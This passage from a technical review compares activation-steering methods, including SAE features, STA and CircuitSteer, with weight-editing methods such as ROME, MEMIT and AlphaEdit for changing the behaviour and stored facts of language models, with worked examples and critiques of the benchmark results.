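The dense edit was much larger, but it lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 2 points, compared with 19 for the SAE edit. An edit's length can therefore be a poor guide to its damage, as we would expect from the Fisher matrix.

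Luo and colleagues conclude that SAE features are better for removing a behaviour and dense steering is better for adding one. The evidence for dense steering is good, but their own same-layer test contradicts the claim about removal, at least for Gemma-2-9B.

### Vectors built from many features

An engineer can also use an SAE to clean up a steering vector. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, do this with a method called Steering Target Atoms (STA). They run the model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers and encode the activations with an SAE. They then keep the features that are both more active and more often active on safe answers, and decode them into one vector:

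$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{j \in S} \Delta a_j\, \mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where $\Delta a_j$ is the mean difference in feature $j$'s activation and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its direction. The last term is the decoder's bias, which is the same for every target.

Wang and colleagues gave this vector the same length as a CAA vector. In the table, the safety column shows the average percentage of safe answers on two tests, and the other column shows GSM8K accuracy in percent.

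| Model | Safety: no edit, CAA, STA | GSM8K: no edit, CAA, STA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 60.0, 79.9, 83.5 | 67.6, 68.5, 65.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 83.9, 95.1, 97.6 | 75.7, 75.2, 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1, 70.7, 72.2 | 44.0, 44.4, 39.4 |

With STA, all three models were 1.5 to 3.6 points safer than with CAA, but they scored 3.5 to 5.0 points lower on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues call the side effects minor. Their overall score for general ability partly hides the loss, because it averages accuracy in percent with a fluency index of about 4 to 5. The comparison matched the two vectors by size, so it doesn't show whether a stronger CAA vector would have made the models as safe as STA did with less damage.

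*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds steering vectors for several layers at once. It looks for pairs of features in successive SAE layers that are active on the same texts and whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10, and keeps the 30 pairs most specific to the behaviour. At each layer, it averages the directions of the chosen features and adds a multiple of this average to the residual stream. Requiring aligned directions is meant to stop the edits at different layers from cancelling each other.

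On harmless prompts in Gemma-2-2B, median perplexity was 27.5 without steering, 30.4 with CircuitSteer, and 41.8 or 46.0 with two single-layer versions of CAA. But the vectors differed in length. CircuitSteer averages feature directions, which makes its vectors fairly short, whereas the length of a CAA vector depends on how far apart the two sets of activations are. Strong CircuitSteer edits also lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy by about 2 points in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

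Saadatinia and colleagues also compared the methods on toxicity, anger and sycophancy, keeping only settings at which the answers' perplexity was between 0.01 and 1.5 times its normal value. CircuitSteer was the only method with a usable setting in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and it had the largest effect in three of them. ITI had the largest effect in four but no usable setting in three others. The lower limit is so loose that a repetitive answer with a tenth of the normal perplexity would pass.

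The ablations partly support the design. For sycophancy in Gemma, only the full method had a usable setting. For toxicity in the same model, dropping the alignment requirement increased the effect from 0.075 to 0.088 and slightly lowered perplexity. For sycophancy in Llama, editing a single layer had a larger effect than the full method (0.193 against 0.128) and kept perplexity much closer to normal.

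### Predicting which features will cause side effects

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features steer more cleanly than others, so that engineers could find them without testing each one. The predictions used properties that take little computation to measure. These include how closely a feature's direction aligns with its neighbours', which other features tend to be active alongside it, and how strongly its direction affects the scores of output tokens.

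Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured their stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the output in the same direction on different texts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output scores so that a feature doesn't get a low spread just because its effect is weak.

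Duan then used the predictions to pick one group of features likely to be clean and another likely to be messy, and steered both on new texts. The table shows the results of the main selection method for each model.

| Model | Collateral spread, predicted clean | Collateral spread, predicted messy | Stability, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.49 | 4.01 | 0.61, 0.54 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.88, 0.80 |
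| Gemma-2-2B | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.17, 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.22, 0.21 |

The clearest reduction in collateral spread was in Llama, where the features predicted to be clean had 26% less. The reductions in Gemma and Pythia were only about 4%, and the one in Pythia could be due to chance. Stability clearly improved only in GPT-2 and Pythia.

Crowded feature directions best predicted collateral spread in GPT-2, but the direct effect on output scores was the best predictor in Pythia and Llama. In Llama, the benefit for predicting collateral spread also disappeared when Duan switched to a dictionary four times as large, so an engineer would have to refit the predictor for each model and dictionary. The measure of damage is also indirect, because it counts changes in other SAE features. A feature that disturbs few of them could still make the model worse at a task such as long division.

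## Changing stored facts by editing weights

Editing a fact is a narrower task than steering. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still place the Louvre in Paris and be able to do long division. The three best-known methods differ in how widely they spread the change. The knowledge-neuron method changes the output vectors of about four neurons, ROME makes a dense rank-one change to one matrix, and MEMIT divides the change among several layers.

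### A matrix as a memory

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the output matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $\mathbf{k}$ is the list of the block's neuron activations at one token. The value is $W\mathbf{k}$, the vector the block adds to the residual stream. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the tower, and the value contains what this layer has stored about it. Attention heads in later layers then copy the information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

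Each of these keys is a pattern over all the block's neurons, so two subjects can share most of their neurons and still have different values. These keys differ from the per-neuron keys in other work, where each neuron's input vector is a separate key, and are unrelated to the keys in attention heads. In Llama 3 8B, one such matrix could store exact values for up to 14,336 linearly independent keys. With more keys, it can only fit the values approximately, and changing one value generally changes others.

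### Four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons responsible for single facts in BERT, which has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. They gave the model prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To score each neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its usual value in 20 steps and added up the gradients of the correct answer's probability. They kept only the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of the same fact.

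On average, this left 4.13 neurons per fact, and two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of them. Facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting the neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

To replace an answer, Dai and colleagues changed each neuron's output vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ to

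$$\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{t} + 8\,\mathbf{t}',$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{t}'$ are the embeddings of the old and new answers. They first dropped any neuron that at least a tenth of the facts with the same relation shared. The new answer became the model's first choice for 34% of facts, against none when they edited random neurons. In another test, they erased whole relations, such as place of birth, by zeroing the output vectors of 20 neurons. Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the erased relation and by 1% to 10% on the others.

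The method did much worse in later models that generate text. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a single knowledge-neuron edit could reduce a model's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks they tried. The method selects neurons without checking what else they do, and the large vector it adds takes effect wherever the neuron is active. Restricting the edit to a few neurons did not protect the model's other abilities, as with the critical units that Qin and colleagues found.

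### The ROME update

In ROME (rank-one model editing), Meng and colleagues first find the subject's key $\mathbf{k}_*$ by putting about 50 short random texts before the subject's name and averaging the activations at the name's last token. They then use gradient descent to find a value $\mathbf{v}_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions for "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes it as a tower.

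The last step changes the matrix so that $\mathbf{k}_*$ produces $\mathbf{v}_*$, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible in total squared error. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^\top}{\mathbf{k}_*^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{k}\mathbf{k}^\top\right],$$

where the average in $C$ runs over keys from encyclopaedia text. Multiplying by any other key $\mathbf{k}$ gives the side effect on it:

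$$\hat{W}\mathbf{k} - W\mathbf{k} = \frac{\mathbf{k}_*^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{k}}{\mathbf{k}_*^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*}\,(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*).$$

Every key's value therefore moves along the same line, by an amount proportional to $\mathbf{k}_*^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{k}$, unless this product is zero. Measured as a fraction of the shift at $\mathbf{k}_*$, the movement has a mean square of $1/(\mathbf{k}_*^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)$ over ordinary text, so a subject with an unusual key is safer to edit than one whose key resembles many others.

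A memory with two neurons illustrates this. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that each key is its own value, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{k}_* = (1, 0), \qquad \mathbf{v}_* = (1, 2).$$

The edit has to move the value of $\mathbf{k}_*$ by $(0, 2)$. Since $C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_* = (5/9, -4/9)$, the value of a key $(k_1, k_2)$ moves by $k_1 - 0.8\,k_2$ times this shift. A simpler update that ignores $C$ would move it by $k_1$ times the shift.

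| Key | Old value | Value after ROME | Share of the shift, ROME | Share of the shift, ignoring $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1.4) | 0.2 | 1 |
| (4, 5) | (4, 5) | (4, 5) | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −0.6) | −0.8 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 2.6) | 1.8 | 1 |

In ordinary text, the two coordinates of a key tend to rise and fall together. ROME disturbs common keys such as (1, 1) and (4, 5) less, and rare ones such as (1, −1) more. This lowers the mean squared share from 5 to 1.8, but (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited key, now has a badly wrong value.

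### Tests on nearby facts

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact benchmark from 21,919 false statements that a model should learn. Each comes with two rewordings and ten neighbourhood prompts. If an edit makes the model place Paris in Italy instead of France, a neighbourhood prompt might test where the model places Marseille. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts on which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the new false one.

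The table shows results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The first two columns give the percentage of prompts on which the model prefers the new answer.

| Method | Original wording | Rewordings | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
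| Fine-tuning with a size limit | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME had the largest effect and did the least damage to nearby facts, so its advantage doesn't depend on how one matches the edits. The knowledge-neuron edits barely changed the target fact but still damaged nearby facts more than ROME did.

The neighbourhood score misses some kinds of damage. If the probability that Marseille is in France falls from 90% to 50% and Italy rises to 40%, the model still passes because France remains more likely than Italy. The score also doesn't cover other facts about the same subject. When the subject's name comes before the question, the key at the end of the name can't depend on what the question asks, so ROME shifts the value in the same way for a question about the tower's height as for one about its location. ROME and MEMIT tend to perform poorly on tests that keep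 the subject but change the relation.

Tests on randomly chosen facts are much less sensitive. On an older benchmark, zsRE, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of unrelated questions correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after every kind of edit. Benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU and GSM8K, can reveal a loss of arithmetic ability, but their scores would hardly change if the model now placed Marseille in Italy.

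Fluency also needs a separate check. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME with texts from size-limited fine-tuning and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent. The automatic measure of repetition had not detected this loss of fluency.

### Writing many facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts. MEMIT puts the new keys in the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the missing parts of their values in the columns of $R$, and changes $W$ by

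$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(\lambda C + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

The constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets the weight of old memories relative to new ones. ROME forces the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT only minimises the total error. For a single fact, MEMIT writes a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the required shift, where $q = \mathbf{k}_*^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_* / \lambda$. This fraction is smaller when the fact's key is common in ordinary text.

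In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It writes a sixth of the shift at the first layer, a fifth of the remainder at the next, and so on, recomputing the activations after each step. If the side effects at the six layers were independent, this would cut the mean squared disturbance to about a sixth of what editing a single layer would cause. But a subject's neighbours may have keys similar to its own at every layer, and the disturbances to them would then add up in the residual stream.

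The table shows GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits. ROME made its edits one after another.

| Method | Original wording | Rewordings | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME worked well up to ten edits but got worse from 32, and eventually scored no better than a model choosing at random between the two answers. MEMIT kept nearly all the new facts, but its neighbourhood score fell by ten points. The paper didn't test reasoning or mathematics.

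### General ability after repeated edits

In 2024, several groups tested whether edited models could still perform other tasks. Gu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and two 7B Llama models with four methods and tested them on eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Performance tended to fall as the number of ROME edits or the size of MEMIT batches increased.

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made up to 1,000 edits in sequence and measured performance on MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and common-sense reasoning. The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent for Llama 2 7B. PMET is a later method related to MEMIT, and MEND uses a second network to turn fine-tuning gradients into weight changes.

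| Edits | Knowledge neurons | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 500 | 0 | – | 0 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | – | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |

Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so a score of zero means the model no longer gave usable answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models returned empty strings or random characters. Damage also showed up later in MMLU scores than in GSM8K scores. After 100 MEMIT edits, MMLU had fallen by less than two points, while GSM8K had fallen from 14.4% to 9.9%.

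MEND's row of excellent scores doesn't show whether its edits worked. When Meng and colleagues tried to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch with MEND, it had almost no effect on those facts. PMET's result also depended on the model. In Mistral 7B, PMET reduced every score to zero by the twentieth edit, while MEMIT left the model's MMLU score nearly unchanged after 50 edits.

Li and colleagues tested whether model size affects the damage from editing, using Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Larger models lost ability more slowly with ROME, but size made no clear difference with MEMIT. They also report that chat models withstand editing better than base models, but their results are mixed. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Mistral scored zero on MMLU, while the base version scored 24.6%.

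### How the damage accumulates

After many edits, a key's value has moved by the sum of the edits' side effects on it. The length of this sum grows with the square root of the number of edits if the side effects point in random directions, and in direct proportion to the number of edits if they point the same way.

Later edits can also undo earlier ones. In the two-neuron example, ROME changed the value of the key (0, 1) to (0, −0.6). Using ROME again to restore the correct value, (0, 1), moves the value of the first key from (1, 2) to (1, 0.72), which undoes 64% of the first edit. Solving for both facts at once, in the spirit of MEMIT, gives both keys the right values. But it also moves the value of the key (1, 1) to (1, 3), because two exact constraints leave no way to protect other keys.

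Experiments show the same kind of interference. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT's neighbourhood score on GPT-J declined steadily as edits were made one at a time. The model forgot only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

Editing also changes the weights substantially. Gu and colleagues found that 20% of the matrix's entries had changed by more than 7.7% of their original size after one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, and 73% had after 15 edits. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that the sum of the absolute values of all the entries rose by 317% over a sequence of edits with ROME and by 61% with MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%.

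### An error in ROME's code

Part of ROME's collapse came from a mistake in its code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, noticed that certain single edits could ruin a model at once, and that these edits involved unusually large weight changes. They traced the problem to the code's use of two different keys. In some places it used the average key $\mathbf{k}_*$, and in others the key from the bare prompt, $\mathbf{k}_o$:

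$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_o)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^\top}{\mathbf{k}_*^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_o}.$$

The denominator is always positive when the same key is used in both places, but two different keys can bring it close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the two-neuron example, a prompt key of (0.9, 1.1) would make the denominator 50 times smaller.

The table shows the effect of using the average key throughout. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J, first applying each edit to a fresh copy of the model, then applying all of them in sequence to one copy.

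| Version and setting | Original wording | Rewordings | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| Corrected code, separate edits | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| Original code, in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| Corrected code, in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |

The correction removed the sudden collapse, so the ROME results in the other 2024 studies may partly reflect the original error. But the edits still caused gradual damage. The neighbourhood score fell from 80.6 to 59.5 over the sequence, and performance on other language tasks also declined.

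### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model lost the fact, then restored the original activations at one place and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. In GPT-2 XL, restoring middle layers at the subject's last token had a large effect. *But is it really in Rome?* points out that the version of causal tracing for feed-forward blocks restores ten layers at once, so it can't identify a single layer.

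Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME to edit each at nine different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how far an edit raised the new answer's probability, the tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had placed there.

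ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% may therefore mostly reflect the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues measured rewordings and neighbouring facts, and when they used MEMIT and fine-tuning. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In the variant most favourable to tracing, the model had to recall a fact despite the same noise that tracing uses, and tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variance.

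The ROME paper partly anticipates this result by conjecturing that any middle layer could store any fact, but that doesn't explain why edits also work at the first layer or near the end. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. They still credit causal tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* examines a related question about attention heads and truthfulness, and argues that testing a location fairly requires the best possible edit there. An engineer who wants to limit side effects should therefore compare edits at several layers instead of relying on causal tracing to choose one.

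### Making each edit smaller

RECT, a method from Gu and colleagues, limits the damage by keeping only part of each update. It ranks the update's entries by their size relative to the original weights and sets all but the top 40% to zero. This kept more than 94% of the edits' success, including on reworded prompts, and improved scores on unrelated facts. It also preserved more of the model's general ability on most tasks, though not reliably on sentiment analysis. Keeping a random 40% of entries worked less well.

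RECT makes a dense update both sparser and smaller. Gu and colleagues didn't compare it with a full update weakened to have the same effect on the target, so the benefit may come from the smaller size alone.

Xu and colleagues restrict the value vector instead. They multiply each coordinate of $\mathbf{v}_*$ by its gradient, keep the coordinates with the largest products and retrain only those, with a penalty on their size. Applied to ROME and MEMIT, this method preserved over 70% of general ability on four tasks during sequential editing of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. The coordinates belong to the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary, so here too the benefit more likely comes from making a smaller change than from changing fewer coordinates.

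### Protecting other keys and outputs

AlphaEdit, a method that Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to leave protected keys completely unchanged. It collects keys from a large body of ordinary text and finds the directions in which they barely vary. If $P$ projects onto those directions, then $P\mathbf{k} \approx 0$ for every protected key, and so

$$(W + \Delta P)\,\mathbf{k} \approx W\mathbf{k}.$$

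AlphaEdit also adds a term that protects the keys of earlier edits. Fang and colleagues reported that adding the projection improved existing methods by 36.7% on average. *CaseEdit* (2025) applies the same kind of constraint to common-sense knowledge in small models.

Protecting some keys can make an edit larger and change the values of unprotected keys. The smallest update that moves the target's value by $\mathbf{r}$ has size $\|\mathbf{r}\| / \|P\mathbf{k}_*\|$, so a target that lies close to the protected keys needs a very large change. In the two-neuron example, suppose all protected keys are multiples of (1, 1). The edit can give (1, 0) its new value without changing the protected values, but it shifts the value of (0, 1) by the same amount in the opposite direction. Each further edit that AlphaEdit protects also constrains the next edit further.

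ROME and AlphaEdit take into account only which keys are common. Curvature-aware methods also use the Fisher matrix $G$, here for changes in the block's output. If $G$ is the same for all keys, the expected damage from a ROME edit with shift $\mathbf{r}$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\mathbf{r}^\top G\,\mathbf{r}}{\mathbf{k}_*^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*}.$$

For one exact edit with a given shift, $G$ doesn't change the best update to the matrix, but it matters when the engineer chooses $\mathbf{v}_*$. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses an approximation of this kind to confine updates to low-curvature directions, and reports that general ability falls by less than 1% on average.

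### Updating a few memory slots

Another approach gives the model a memory that is easier to edit. A memory layer replaces a feed-forward block with a very large table of slots, each with its own key and value vector, and each token reads only a few of them. Changing a slot therefore has no direct effect on tokens that don't read it, whereas a ROME edit shifts the value of almost every key at least slightly.

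Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used this property in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They trained only the slots that the model used much more often for the new facts than for ordinary text. After the model learned the new facts, its score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning.

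The three methods taught the model about the same amount, so this is close to a matched comparison. The very large difference is good evidence for confining updates to slots that the model rarely reads when processing other texts. It is weaker evidence for sparsity in general, because neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning included a mechanism for protecting old knowledge, such as the one in AlphaEdit. Updating slots also requires a model with memory layers, so engineers can't apply the method directly to a standard Llama model.

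### Letting the model write its own answer

Most older tests of edited facts make the task too easy. They often give the model the correct beginning of the answer, check only whether it predicts the next token, and stop where the correct answer ends. In actual use, the model writes the whole answer itself, and the user also sees anything it adds afterwards.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues edited facts from standard question-answering benchmarks and had the models write complete answers without the help they had in earlier tests. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. When the researchers made edits one after another, existing methods failed badly by 1,000 edits.

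Engineers comparing editing methods should have the edited model write full answers about the edited fact and neighbouring facts, and repeat the test after later edits.
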